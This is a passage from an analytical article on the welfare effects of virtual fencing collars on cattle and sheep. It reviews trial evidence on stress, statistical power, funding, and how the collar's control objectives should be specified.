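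Avoidance behaviors included running, jumping, rearing, falling and hunching. The researchers ranked the treatments from least to most unpleasant as control, beep, bark, electric pulse and restraint, the order they had predicted.

That ranking combines two measures that give different orders. The pulse ranks above the bark because of how the ewes behaved, and restraint ranks above the pulse because of cortisol. The electric pulse would be the mildest treatment on cortisol alone, milder even than standing in the room, but it was the worst of the four treatments scored for behaviour. The researchers had no behavioural scores for restraint, because a ewe can do little while somebody is holding her.

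A small effect of the pulse would be hard to detect, because cortisol rose from about 17 nmol/L to a peak of 94 even in the control ewes, which got no beep, bark or shock. Being moved and sampled probably accounts for much of that rise, even though the ewes had two weeks of practice. A minute upside down raised cortisol enough to stand out from this background, but even that result is uncertain. The probability that chance alone would produce differences in peak cortisol as large as those between the treatments is 0.001 in the paper's text but 0.08 in its table, which misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. Average cortisol over the hour did not differ significantly between treatments.

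Body temperature did not differ between any of the groups, including the restrained one. Since it did not detect the stress of restraint in this experiment, which sheep are known to dislike, the normal temperatures after the electric pulse do not show that the pulse caused no stress.

Some of the behavioural signs were also hard to interpret. Ewes that got the pulse held their ears back 43% of the time, compared with 12% in the control group, but earlier studies disagree about whether sheep hold their ears back during good or bad experiences. Ewes that heard the beep kept their heads up all the time, compared with 62% of the time for the controls, and none of them sniffed around. The researchers called the beep benign, which seems fair for a new sound that made the ewes alert but did not make them try to escape. Fisher and Cornish found very little published work on whether the warning sound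 itself could harm animals.

The comparison with shearing also needs care. The restraint lasted a minute and the three pulses about ten seconds in total, including the gaps, which the paper acknowledges probably affected the cortisol results. Farmers usually shear a sheep about once a year, while a repeatedly shocked animal can get dozens of pulses in a day. The pulses came from a dog-training collar set to level 4 of 18, so the result does not transfer directly to a commercial virtual fencing collar.

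An earlier experiment on beef cattle had a similar result. According to Lee and Campbell, neither stress hormones nor heart rate differed significantly between cattle that got an electric pulse and cattle held in a crush, the metal stall in which farmers restrain cattle for treatment. Together, the experiments suggest that a few shocks do not raise stress hormones more than ordinary farm handling does, but they provide much less evidence about how painful the shocks are.

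### Matching the measure to the stage of learning

Lee and Campbell, who work at CSIRO, the agency behind the eShepherd algorithm, choose proxies according to the animal's stage of learning. For the first minutes, they recommend measures of short-lived stress, such as blood hormones, heart rate and immediate reactions. For animals that have learned the system, they recommend cortisol in faeces, milk or hair, along with weight and daily patterns of behaviour.

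They also say that effects should be minimal while the animal is learning and adapting, and that its measures should then match those of a control group or fall within its own normal range.

Their framework adds two checks that use the collar's data. An anxious rodent keeps close to walls, and a cow who did not understand where the virtual boundary was might stay close to the physical fences in the same way. Position records would show this, and Lee and Campbell knew of no such pattern in the studies using eShepherd or hand-operated collars. They also suggest an alert for any animal that receives a pulse after every warning, so that somebody can check the animal and the equipment.

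It makes sense to use different measures at different times, since hair cortisol can't show how an animal responded in the first ten minutes and a startle score reveals little about the third month. The standards for judging the results are weaker. Lee and Campbell do not define "minimal", and a trial with few animals and a noisy proxy can easily miss a real difference from the control group. The most serious problem is that a group average can look normal even when one or two animals are shocked repeatedly and never reach the last stage.

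### Asking the animal

Some tests use an animal's choices to measure what it likes and dislikes. In a preference test, the animal chooses between two options. In an aversion test, researchers see whether it avoids a place where something unpleasant happened. They can also make an option take more effort, to find out how hard the animal will work to get something or to avoid it. For example, Hall Hansson cites work showing that dairy cows will walk a long way to reach pasture.

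Virtual fencing trials have come close to measuring how much cattle dislike the shock, but their results have other possible explanations. *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?* describes earlier tests in which cattle had to cross a virtual boundary to reach feed. Over eight individual tests, the animals became unwilling to approach the feed. They may have disliked the shock enough to give up the food, or they may have just learned that this part of the paddock was off limits. A trial with heifers, *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing*, had a related problem, since differences in learning speed could reflect how much each heifer disliked the pulse or how much she wanted the feed.

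There seems to be no published test in which cattle or sheep choose between virtual and electric fencing, or in which researchers measure how strongly the animals want to avoid a pulse. In a simple test, researchers could let trained cows choose each morning between two equally good paddocks, one with a virtual boundary and one with an electric wire, and swap the sides regularly. To measure aversion to the pulse, they could increase the feed beyond the boundary until a cow crossed, and compare that amount with what it took to get her through a muddy gateway or past a barking dog. An ethics committee would have to weigh the harm of the extra shocks in the feed test, whereas the paddock test would need few shocks, if any, once the cows were trained.

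**Judgement bias.** People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst from an ambiguous situation, and other animals may do the same. Arnott describes the 2004 experiment that started this line of research. Researchers trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another to avoid a blast of noise. When the researchers played tones in between, rats living with damp bedding and unpredictable routines were less likely to treat them as a sign of food.

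The training takes a long time, which makes the test impractical on farms. The test also may not measure mood. Welfare Footprint's *Cognitive Bias Tests* argues that an animal that responds hopefully to an ambiguous signal may just be more willing to take risks. Sheep just released from shearing can make more hopeful choices than unshorn sheep, even though their blood shows that shearing stressed them, possibly because they are relieved that it is over.

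Most judgement-bias tests for cattle were designed for calves. In *Developing a feasible and sensitive judgement bias task in dairy cows*, Kremer, van Reenen and colleagues (2021) worked on three for adults. Nobody seems to have published a judgement-bias test of virtually fenced animals.

**Attention bias.** Anxious animals pay more attention to possible threats. The test needs no training, and researchers have checked it with drugs. In an experiment that Arnott describes, researchers briefly showed sheep a dog through a window, then covered the window. Sheep given a drug to make them anxious spent longer watching the place where the dog had been and were less likely to eat.

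*The influence of pharmacologically-induced affective states on attention bias in sheep* (Monk, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested attention bias in 80 ewes given either saline or a drug meant to make them anxious, calm or happy. A replication, *Attention Bias Test Measures Negative But Not Positive Affect in Sheep* (Monk, Lee and colleagues, 2020), supported using the test for negative states but found that it could not distinguish sheep given the drug meant to make them happy from untreated ones. The test may therefore detect anxiety caused by the collar, but not contentment.

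It is uncertain whether judgement and attention bias tests reliably measure a sheep's mood. In *Pharmacologically-induced stress has minimal impact on judgement and attention biases in sheep*, a drug that mimics stress barely changed the results of either test, and a sheep's result on one did not predict its result on the other. If both tests measured the same mood, their results should agree at least roughly.

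*An investigation of the impact of virtual fencing technology on sheep welfare*, a conference abstract, describes the attention-bias test in virtually fenced sheep. The full trial has 96 ewes, half lowland and half hill breeds. All wear Nofence collars, but only half are behind virtual fences. After 38 days, the researchers opened an umbrella for ten seconds as the threat and filmed each ewe for two minutes. In the first cohort of 32 ewes, neither the fence nor the breed made a difference to how long they watched, where they stood or how soon they ate.

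The same ewes also spent two minutes alone in a weighing crate on four occasions, while researchers counted calls, jumps, headbutts and other signs of agitation. Only one of 26 comparisons was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In that comparison, lowland ewes behind a virtual fence and hill ewes behind a physical one differed in how often they lifted a foot, so breed could explain the difference.

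These results are encouraging for the collars, but each group had only eight ewes, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The test measured each ewe's general state away from the fence, so a ewe could be calm in the test pen and still become anxious every time she grazed near the boundary.

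## What have the welfare trials found?

Most welfare trials have compared cattle behind a virtual fence with cattle behind an electric one, and most found no significant difference in average stress hormones, weight, milk yield or lying time. However, milk cortisol rose in a herd of dairy cows in a 2021 trial, and in a 2026 trial heifers behind a virtual fence had more cortisol in their hair than the control group. The main trials were small, with no more than four separate groups of animals for each type of fence, so they could detect a severe effect on a whole herd but could not show that the two types are equally good for the animals.

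### Beef cattle

Early eShepherd trials on beef cattle lasted 16 days at most. *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior* (Campbell, Lea and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer trial at CSIRO with 64 Angus steers in eight groups of eight. Each group had nine days to settle in a paddock of about 10 hectares. The researchers then reduced each paddock to 6 hectares for about four weeks, using an eShepherd boundary for four groups and electric tape for the other four.

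Cortisol in the faeces averaged 16.4 nanograms per gram behind the virtual fence and 18.2 behind the tape. The virtually fenced steers lay down for 11.6 hours a day, 16 minutes less than the steers behind tape. The researchers ran the trial twice, with four groups each time, and the weight results were mixed. In the first run the virtually fenced steers gained 32 kg and the steers behind tape gained 49 kg, while in the second the gains were 20 kg and 17 kg. The researchers suspected that the grass differed between paddocks, but they had not measured it.

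Over the whole trial, 28.5% of warnings ended in an electric pulse. Group figures ranged from 26% to 51% in the first week of fencing and from 11% to 24% in the third. They rose again in the last week, to between 20% and 35%, perhaps because the steers wanted the fresh grass beyond the line. The last week's range leaves out animals whose only warning that week ended in a pulse. With them included, one group's figure was 59%.

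*Supporting rotational grazing systems with virtual fencing* (Grinnell, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of moving boundaries. The researchers split 32 German heifers into four groups of eight, two behind Nofence virtual boundaries and two behind electric wire, and moved each group to a new half-hectare paddock every three or four days. The trial had two 15-day periods with a 20-day break between them. Only 2% to 6% of warnings ended in an electric pulse, although the 16 virtually fenced heifers escaped 22 times in the first period and three times in the second.

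Faecal cortisol did not differ significantly between the fences in that trial, but the researchers removed 5.5% of the cortisol readings as outliers to improve the fit of their model, and removed none from any other measure. An unusually high reading may be a laboratory error or may come from a distressed animal, so readers need to see the result with the outliers included.

The virtually fenced heifers gained less weight in both periods, at 0.10 kg a day against 0.28 kg in the first and 1.13 kg against 1.42 kg in the second, or about 7 kg less per heifer over the 30 days. Grinnell and colleagues call the gains similar because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a test statistic of 3.7 against a threshold of 3.84.

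Cattle got far more pulses in an Oklahoma trial, *Virtual fences are not more stressful than conventional electric fences* (Jeffus, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which tested Vence collars on animals that moved to a new paddock every Monday. A four-week pilot study compared 31 virtually fenced heifers in one pasture with 24 heifers behind electric wire in another. The eight-week main study divided 59 cows and heifers among four pastures, two for each kind of fence.

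In the main study, the virtually fenced cattle got an average of 506 half-second pulses each. One animal got 2,306, or about 41 a day and 19 minutes of shocks in total. The collar's rules help explain these numbers. An animal that stayed in the 50-metre zone along the boundary got an 800-volt pulse every five seconds for 100 seconds. After a three-minute pause the pulses began again, and this cycle repeated for about 20 minutes before the collar shut off. One visit could therefore bring nearly 100 pulses, while a Nofence collar stops after three.

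Jeffus and colleagues found no significant effect of fence type on hormones in hair or faeces, on standing time or on how often the cattle lay down, though the virtually fenced cattle moved more at the start of the main study. In the pilot, heifers that got more pulses had more cortisol in their hair (a correlation of 0.79) and stood for longer (0.83), but these figures seem to come from only seven animals. In the main study, cattle that got more pulses had slightly less cortisol, so the relationship is unclear. The paper's summary nevertheless states that pulse counts did not correlate with signs of stress.

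*Cortisol in Manure from Cattle Enclosed with Nofence Virtual Fencing* (Sonne, Alstrup and colleagues, 2022) reports on five of the 12 cows that Aaser and colleagues followed on the Danish island of Fanø. In 46 manure samples collected over 18 days as the cows got used to the collars, cortisol averaged 20.6 nanograms per gram and showed no trend. The study had no control group, and it had almost no baseline because the virtual boundary went live a day and a half after the cows arrived.

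Sonne and colleagues also compared each cow's cortisol with her running total of warnings and pulses. Because a running total can only rise, this comparison mostly tests whether cortisol rose over the 18 days, and it could easily miss a brief rise after a bad escape. The researchers concluded that virtual fencing did not impair the cows' welfare, but suggested that future studies include a control group.

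*Evaluation of blood markers of stress in beef cows* (2025) found no major change in blood markers of stress and inflammation in cattle new to the collars.

The clearest contrary result comes from a trial with young dairy heifers in northern Sweden. Liffen and colleagues found 18.6 picograms of cortisol per milligram of hair in the virtually fenced heifers, 60% more than the 11.6 in the control group. They also found differences in body weight and suggested that the virtually fenced heifers had put less energy into growth, possibly because they moved more. They did not account for hair colour, which affects cortisol readings.

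Virtually fenced cattle therefore seem to have grown more slowly in the Swedish trial, the German trial and the first run of the Australian trial, but not in the second. The Tasmanian heifers described earlier also gained as much weight behind a virtual fence as behind an electric one. The pattern is weak, and differences in grass could explain some of it, but it still deserves a proper test because farmers also care about weight.

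### Dairy cows

Dairy cows are a harder test because many farmers give them a fresh strip of grass every day. An eShepherd trial published in 2021 used this method with 30 cows, which grazed behind an electric front fence for ten days, had three days of training, and then grazed behind a virtual front fence for ten days.

Milk yield, weight and lying time did not differ between the electric-fence and virtual-fence periods. Milk cortisol and grazing also did not differ during the first three days behind the virtual fence. On days four to six, the cows grazed less, moved less and ruminated more. On day five, their milk cortisol was higher than on the first day behind the virtual fence and than on one of the days behind the electric fence.

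Several features of the trial could explain why it differs from the others. The boundary moved every day, so the cows kept meeting it in a new place. They also had a strong reason to test it, because the new strip held 14 to 15 kg of dry matter per cow, probably most of what she ate that day. But the trial compared one herd with itself at different times, so a change in the weather or the grass would have looked like an effect of the fence.

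The data were also limited. The researchers measured grazing in only six cows and took cortisol samples on only three days for each fence. Their statistical test did not correct for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. Ten days was too short to show whether the changes would last. Not all the changes suggest stress, since stressed cattle usually ruminate less and these cows ruminated more.

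Two later trials ran for longer. In *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing*, Fuchs, Stachowicz and colleagues (2024) followed 20 Swiss dairy cows in four groups of five for eight weeks. Two groups had a Nofence boundary 10 to 15 metres inside one edge of their paddock, and the other two had an electric wire in the same position. Each group moved to a new paddock three times. Two cows fell ill for unrelated reasons, which left 18 in the analysis.

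The eight virtually fenced cows received 860 warnings and 55 pulses, so about 6% of warnings ended in a pulse. None received a pulse in the last week. Their milk cortisol, milk yield, feed intake, weight and lying time did not differ significantly from those of the cows kept behind electric wire.

The virtually fenced cows, however, pushed their herdmates about six more times per cow over 23 observation days. The difference was significant only in the first three weeks with the fence on. Fuchs and colleagues suggest frustration as a possible cause. These cows had also pushed more before the fence was switched on, though not significantly, so some of them may already have been more prone to pushing.

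*Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* is the closest test of the 2021 result. The Dutch researchers compared Nofence boundaries with electric fencing in 64 cows over four weeks. They found no difference between the fences in behaviour, feed intake, milk yield, or cortisol in milk and hair, whether the cows moved to a new plot daily or weekly. They took one of the milk samples about five days after training ended, the point at which cortisol had risen in the 2021 trial.

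These trials make a lasting rise in the average cow's cortisol less likely, but they do not rule it out. Both herds spent about half of each day indoors with a mixed ration, so they had less reason to push against the boundary. Both wore Nofence collars, which give a longer warning than many others. The Dutch trial also had only one plot for each combination of fence and schedule, so differences between plots could have hidden an effect of the fence.

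Later papers have tended to repeat the reassuring part of the 2021 result. Fuchs and colleagues list its cortisol and grazing figures among those that were comparable between fences. *Daily Behavioral Grazing Patterns of Beef Cattle* (Confessore, Aquilani and colleagues, 2026) mentions that rumination did not change in the first three days but omits the change on days four to six.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

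The usual conclusion is that virtual fencing has little effect on welfare. The review *Influence of Virtual Fencing Technology in Cattle Management and Animal Welfare* (2025) calls the effects "generally minimal" and cites the dung samples from the Danish trial as part of its evidence, even though that trial had no control group.

Researchers use a significance test to look for strong evidence against the assumption that the two fences have the same effect. If they find none, the effects may be similar, or the trial may be too small to show a difference.

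To show that the fences are equivalent, researchers need a different test, in which they first choose the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin. Then they work out the range of true differences that fits their data, and claim equivalence only if the whole range lies inside the margin. The papers by Campbell, Fuchs, Grinnell, Jeffus and their colleagues set no margin. Campbell and colleagues judged the loss of 16 minutes' lying time a day to be small, but only after measuring it.

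The effective sample size of a fencing trial depends mainly on the number of groups, even when each group has many animals, because cattle in one paddock share the same grass, weather and boundary, and they follow one another. If one steer leads seven others across the line, the eight crossings are really a single event.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If a trial has N animals in groups of m, they carry about as much information as this many independent animals:

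N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Campbell and colleagues had 32 steers behind each kind of fence, in groups of eight. If ρ, the correlation between steers in the same group, is 0.2, those 32 steers are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, to about seven. The researchers analysed the steers as individuals, which makes any result look more certain than it is. Their first weight comparison, for example, had 16 steers per fence type, but these came from only two paddocks each. Different grass in one paddock could have produced much of the 17 kg gap.

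The following calculation shows how large a difference a trial can find with four groups behind each kind of fence. It assumes that each group supplies one number, such as its average cortisol, and that these numbers have a standard deviation of s.

1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71s.
2. With eight groups in all, the difference has to reach 2.45 standard errors, or 1.73s, to be significant at the usual 5% level.
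3. If the true difference were exactly 1.73s, the trial would detect it only about half the time, because chance would often make the measured difference smaller.
4. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the usual target, the true difference has to be about 3.37 standard errors, or 2.4s.

A difference of 2.4s is very large, though slightly less extreme than it sounds because group averages vary less than individual animals do. With groups of eight and a ρ of 0.2, it equals about 1.3 standard deviations between individual steers. With only two groups behind each fence, the detectable difference rises to about 5.7s, or 3.1 standard deviations between individuals.

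| Trial | Collar | Animals | Groups behind each fence | Time with the fence on | Warnings ending in a pulse | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | eShepherd | 64 steers | 4 | About 4 weeks | 28% | 2.4s |
| Grinnell and colleagues | Nofence | 32 heifers | 2 | Two spells of 15 days | 2% to 6% | 5.7s |
| Jeffus and colleagues, main study | Vence | 59 cows and heifers | 2 | 8 weeks | No data on warnings | 5.7s |
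| Fuchs and colleagues | Nofence | 20 dairy cows | 2 | 8 weeks | 6% | 5.7s |
| *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* | Nofence | 64 dairy cows | 1 for each schedule | 4 weeks | 2% to 7% by week four | No repeat plots to estimate s |

Jeffus and colleagues treated each pasture as one observation, which left their trial with little power to detect a difference in stress. At the end of the main study, the stress hormone corticosterone averaged 223 nanograms per gram of faeces behind the virtual fence and 265 behind the electric one. Their standard errors imply a standard deviation between pastures of about 53. At the 90% confidence level usual for equivalence tests, these data fit a true difference anywhere from 197 lower behind the virtual fence to 113 higher. The trial therefore can't rule out that virtual fencing raised the hormone by about 40%. For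 an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the true level behind the virtual fence would have had to be about 565, more than double the level behind the electric one.

Combining trials can make smaller differences detectable. The five trials in the table had a total of 12 groups behind each kind of fence, so a pooled analysis could detect a difference of about 1.2s if their measurements were comparable. A single trial would need 17 groups behind each kind of fence to detect a difference of 1s. Measuring every group before the fence is turned on can also reduce the number of groups needed, because it removes some of the variation unrelated to the fence.

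The trials also differ in whether cortisol was higher or lower behind the virtual fence. It was a little lower in Campbell's trial and in the final samples of Jeffus's main study, but higher in the Swedish heifers and, on one day, in the 2021 dairy herd. If virtual fencing raised the average animal's cortisol, most trials should show an increase, even when the difference is not significant. The mixed results are therefore probably the best argument that any effect on the average animal's stress hormones is modest.

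Group averages are much weaker evidence about repeatedly shocked animals than about the group as a whole. If one steer in a group of eight has twice the normal cortisol, the group's average rises by only 12.5%, which none of these trials could reliably detect. Comparing individuals within a herd by the number of pulses they received is a better way to find such animals. Grinnell and colleagues did this and found no significant link with either cortisol or weight gain. Jeffus and colleagues found a link in their pilot but not in their main study.

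### The choice of comparator

A farmer who grazes cattle in strips would probably use an electric fence if they didn't use collars, so an electric fence is the natural comparison. A trial that finds the two about equal shows that replacing the wire with a collar does not add much harm, but not that either fence is harmless.

Campbell, Fuchs, Grinnell and their colleagues put collars on all their cattle, including the control group behind the electric fence, and Jeffus and colleagues did the same in their main study. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the sounds and pulses, but comparing the groups would not show whether wearing a collar bothers cattle.

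These four papers also don't report how many shocks the electric fence gave the control animals over the whole trial. Campbell and colleagues watched three of their four groups meet the electric tape for the first time. Most animals touched it or put their noses up to it and turned away, and none ran or broke through. Fuchs and colleagues never saw a cow touch an electric wire during two-hour observations on 23 days. Jeffus and colleagues called the missing counts a weakness of their study and assumed that animals touched the wire less often than they received pulses from the collar.

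The two kinds of shock may affect cattle differently. Fuchs and colleagues cite a German experiment in which heifers resumed grazing much sooner after a collar's pulse than after a shock from an electric fence. The electric fences also varied in strength between trials. Campbell and colleagues used a 0.25 J energiser, close to the 0.22 J that Gallagher now specifies for an eShepherd collar, while the German trial used one of up to 4.1 J.

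Most of the virtual boundaries were simple. Campbell's steers had one straight virtual line across a paddock with ordinary fences on its other sides. Fuchs's cows had one virtual side, and Grinnell's heifers had electric wire 5 metres beyond the virtual line on two sides of every paddock. A farm that uses virtual boundaries on all sides gives animals more chances to have problems with them.

An electric fence is a poor comparison where farmers would otherwise use a hedge, a wall or plain wire. These barriers can injure animals, but they don't give shocks, so a collar adds a new unpleasant experience. None of the main trials compared collars with a non-electric fence.

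On hill land or open range, the alternative to virtual fencing may be a much larger field. Campbell's trial cannot show how losing 4 of their 10 hectares affects cattle, because both fences excluded them from the same amount of land. Confessore and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of lost space, in a 36-day trial on two groups of 13 pregnant Limousin cows in Italy. One group had 15 hectares throughout. The other grazed in strips behind a Nofence boundary, with its area increasing in steps from 4.5 to 14 hectares.

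Both groups spent similar total time grazing, ruminating and resting, and had similar hair cortisol, but the timing of these activities differed. The strip-grazed cows grazed mostly in the late afternoon and evening and ruminated more at night and in the early afternoon, while the cows in the large field showed the opposite pattern. The researchers do not treat this as a welfare problem, and it may not be one. The cause of the difference is uncertain because there was only one group for each kind of grazing, and five cows calved during the trial in the large field compared with one in the strips.

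In the latest German work, cattle moved in similar ways behind virtual and electric fences. The University of Göttingen's press release, *Drawing the line* (2026), says this puts common welfare concerns "into perspective". *Virtual Fence and Electric Fence Have Similar Effect on Cattle Grazing Behavior* (2026), a summary from the American farming non-profit NCAT, makes the stronger claim that the study puts those concerns to rest. It adds that cattle avoided the edges of the field behind both fences and spread out more evenly behind the virtual one.

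This result is helpful because cattle that were frightened of an invisible line might crowd into the middle of the field. But where cattle walk is weak evidence of how much an electric pulse hurts. If they avoid the edges behind both fences, it would also be useful to know how they use a field with neither type of fence.

### What the critics count

McCormick and Stokes take a much less favourable view of some of the same trials, largely because they count the shocks. They cite the 28.5% of warnings that ended in a shock in Campbell's trial, and 39.8% in a trial of dairy cows that grazed in tight groups. They also cite an older experiment in which about half the cattle learned to respect an electric fence without getting a shock, whereas every animal in the virtual fencing trials they discuss got at least one. They describe the results as a "significant welfare insult".

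Some of McCormick and Stokes's figures need correcting. The dairy cows in their 39.8% example got 1 to 6.5 shocks a day, which matches the herd that Lomax and colleagues studied, but that herd got a shock after only about 16% of warnings. They also describe Campbell's range of one to six as shocks "per audio warning", but it is the number of times a steer heard the sound and got a shock before it first responded to the sound alone.

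Campbell and colleagues' paper already answers part of the criticism. The share of warnings ending in a pulse was highest in the first week, and the researchers found no steer that was unable to learn. Cattle likewise have most of their contact with a new electric wire on the first day. The later Nofence trials support these findings, since at most about 6% of warnings ended in a pulse once cattle had some experience. The Vence trial doesn't, because its animals averaged nine pulses a day for eight weeks.

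Two of McCormick and Stokes's criticisms still stand. The paddocks in Campbell's trial were simpler than many real ones. A virtual fence probably also gives cattle more shocks than a visible one, though trials would have to count the shocks from both fences to show how many more.

The remaining disagreement is partly about values. If a brief, painful shock is bad in itself, normal cortisol the next morning does not make up for it. If the main worry is that animals live in lasting fear, the hormone and behaviour results matter more. Both concerns are reasonable, so a trial should report how many pulses each animal got as well as the herd's average hormone level. Jeffus and colleagues deserve credit for doing this, because readers could not have guessed from the paper's reassuring title that the trial involved 2,306 pulses.

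### Who supplied and paid for the trials

Companies were involved in several of the trials, though sometimes only in a small way. Agersens, which then sold eShepherd, gave Campbell and colleagues technical support with the neckbands. According to the paper, the company had no say in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. But the researchers worked for CSIRO, which had licensed the technology to Agersens and so had an interest in its success.

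Todd Parker, who co-wrote the paper on the Oklahoma trial, was a Vence employee. The paper discloses that he was involved in management decisions about its subject and that the other authors had no financial interest. A grant from the US Department of Agriculture and the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, helped pay the publication fees.

Germany's research ministry funded Grinnell and colleagues, who declared no conflict of interest. Italian public grants paid for Confessore and colleagues' trial. Researchers at public institutes and a university ran the Swiss dairy trial, and Wageningen Livestock Research ran the Dutch one. One of the Danish researchers worked for the Wadden Sea National Park.

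Company involvement does not obviously explain the reassuring results, since publicly funded researchers reached much the same conclusions and the trial with a Vence employee among its authors reported the highest pulse counts. Access to data is a bigger problem. Confessore and colleagues had to ask Nofence for their collar records. Campbell and colleagues will not share their neckband data, which are commercially confidential, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis of warnings and pulses with the group as the statistical unit.

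## What should the system be told to optimise?

Every trial of a collar also tests the instructions written for it. Those instructions have to balance keeping the herd in against the shocks needed to do it, and their wording matters most for animals that don't behave like the average cow. Halter and Nofence describe their aims in words rather than formulas, so the formulas below are illustrations, though each has some counterpart in products on sale.

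### Three specifications

For a herd of 100 cows on one day, let X be the number of escapes, nᵢ the number of pulses that cow i gets, and eᵢ the energy of each of her pulses in joules.

One option is to contain the herd with the weakest pulse that works:

for each cow i, minimise eᵢ subject to P(cow i turns back | eᵢ) ≥ 0.95

The controller looks for the smallest energy that turns an individual cow at least a set share of the time, for example 95%. Halter's adaptive pulse comes closest to this. The formula does not limit the number of pulses, so it would allow a cow to get 50 weak pulses a day.

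A second option is to minimise a weighted sum of escapes and pulses:

minimise a × X + b × (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₀₀)

Here a is the weight given to an escape and b the weight given to a pulse. With a = 20 and b = 1, the system will deliver up to 20 pulses to prevent one escape. A farmer who keeps a boundary that causes 40 pulses a day and prevents two escapes is accepting the same trade-off, even if nobody has written it down.

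The third option is to contain the herd under a hard limit on the pulses each cow can get:

minimise X subject to nᵢ ≤ K for every cow i

When a cow has had K pulses, the collar switches off and alerts a person, who takes over. This limit applies however many escapes further pulses would prevent.

### The hungry, the deaf and the frightened

| | Weakest pulse | Weighted sum | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
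| Hungry cow | Raises the energy until she turns back, and leaves her hungry | Keeps giving pulses as long as they turn her often enough | Lets her through after K pulses and alerts a person |
| Deaf cow | Gives her a weak pulse at every approach | Gives her a pulse at every approach | Gives her up to K pulses every day until a person moves her |
| Frightened cow | Raises the energy for next time if she ran through the pulse | Withholds the pulse only if the records show that it doesn't stop a running cow | Gives her up to K pulses within seconds, then stops |

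Under the weighted sum, the controller spares animals that ignore shocks and keeps shocking those that respond. With the weights above, a pulse is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than one in 20. Suppose a deaf cow would walk out on 90% of her approaches without a pulse and on 10% with one. Each pulse then prevents 0.8 of an escape on average, which counts as much as 16 pulses, so the controller shocks her every time. If she approaches ten times a day, she gets ten pulses a day for as long as she wears the collar. A cow heading for her calf gets none if a pulse would turn her only three times in 100.

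The total pulse count also doesn't show how the pulses are shared among the cows. Squaring each cow's count before adding gives more weight to cows that get many pulses. If 40 cows get one pulse each, the sum of squares is 40. If three cows get seven, seven and six, and 20 others get one each, the total is still 40 pulses but the sum of squares is 154. A controller that minimised the sum of squares would do much more to reduce the pulses those three cows get.

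Only the hard limit alerts anyone to the hungry cow, because it lets her cross the boundary. The farmer then has a reason to check the grass, but getting through also encourages her to try again.

A limit on its own does little to protect a frightened herd. If 100 cows bolt and K is three, the collars can give 300 pulses in a few seconds, so the system needs a separate rule about the animal's state. Fisher, Roche and colleagues (2026) set out a minimum in their review, *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare*. They want collars to withhold cues from a cow that is trotting or running, has stood still for a long time, is at a water trough or has had an unusually high number of shocks. They also want herding systems to stop when a cow cannot respond, for example because something blocks the lane.

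*Electric shock control of farmed animals* (Grumett and Butterworth, 2022) reports that, by Nofence's specifications, its collars already withhold the pulse from an animal moving very slowly or very quickly. Yet the Danish cows in Nofence collars received an average of just over three pulses each during their mass escapes, so any speed rule in those collars did not protect them.

Training needs its own value of K. Verdon cites earlier studies in which cows got between two and ten shocks in their first 24 hours of training, so a limit of three a day would switch off many collars before the cows had learned anything. For trained cows, a weekly limit is more useful than a daily one, because three shocks a day can add up to 90 in a month. In the Tasmanian herd of 80 cows wearing Halter collars, a limit of ten a week would have referred at least four cows to a person in the third week after training.

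The Animal Welfare Committee recommended moving any animal that consistently fails to respond into another kind of containment, so the farmer needs somewhere else to keep such animals. The committee also wanted the software to identify them. Dairy farms with milking robots already have a similar arrangement. Cows walk to the robot by themselves, and a farmer brings in the "fetch cows", those that have passed a set limit such as time since their last milking. Goldsmith, in *Encouraging Voluntary Visits in Automatic Milking Systems*, describes finding and fetching them as a drain on time and labour, and gives advice for when there are too many. A hard limit on shocks would also leave the farmer with animals to find and move. Some of the burden of a badly placed fence would then fall on the farmer, who can move it but would also have a reason to ask for a higher limit.

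### Goodhart's law and Nofence's 96%

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They start changing whatever affects the number, including things unrelated to what it was meant to measure.

The success ratio is the obvious candidate for optimisation in virtual fencing. Nofence gave AgTechNavigator a figure of more than 96%, based on over 20 million grazing days. This is credible because it fits the German and Swiss trials of the company's collars.

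Suppose again that a herd of 100 cows meets the boundary 1,000 times a day, and 40 of those contacts end in a pulse. A Nofence collar can give up to three pulses per contact, so 40 is the lowest possible total of pulses. Spread evenly, 40 pulses a day is 0.4 per cow, or one every two and a half days. If three cows receive half of the pulses, each gets nearly seven a day, while the other 97 get about one every five days. This split is plausible, since a few animals often receive a large share of a day's cues.

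If the farmer moved the herd from a square paddock of 4 hectares to one of 1 hectare, a cow wandering at random would spend 19% of her time within five metres of the edge, up from about 10%. Her contacts with the boundary, and so her shocks, might roughly double, but the ratio would stay at 96%.

| Herd of 100 cows | Contacts a day | Success ratio | Pulses a day | Pulses for each of the three most-shocked cows |
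|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses spread evenly | 1,000 | 96% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Three cows take half | 1,000 | 96% | 40 | 6.7 |
| Smaller paddocks, three take half | 2,000 | 96% | 80 | 13.3 |
| Smaller paddocks and a better ratio | 2,000 | 97% | 60 | 10 |
| Larger paddocks and a worse ratio | 400 | 94% | 24 | 4 |

The last two rows pose the biggest problem for ranking farms or products by the ratio, because the herd with the best score gets two and a half times as many shocks as the herd with the worst.

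The company-wide figure has the same problem, because the published 96% is consistent with very different numbers of pulses. If the animals in Nofence's records averaged ten contacts a day, there would be 200 million contacts, and the 4% that ended in a pulse would number 8 million. If they averaged two a day, 1.6 million contacts would have ended in a pulse.

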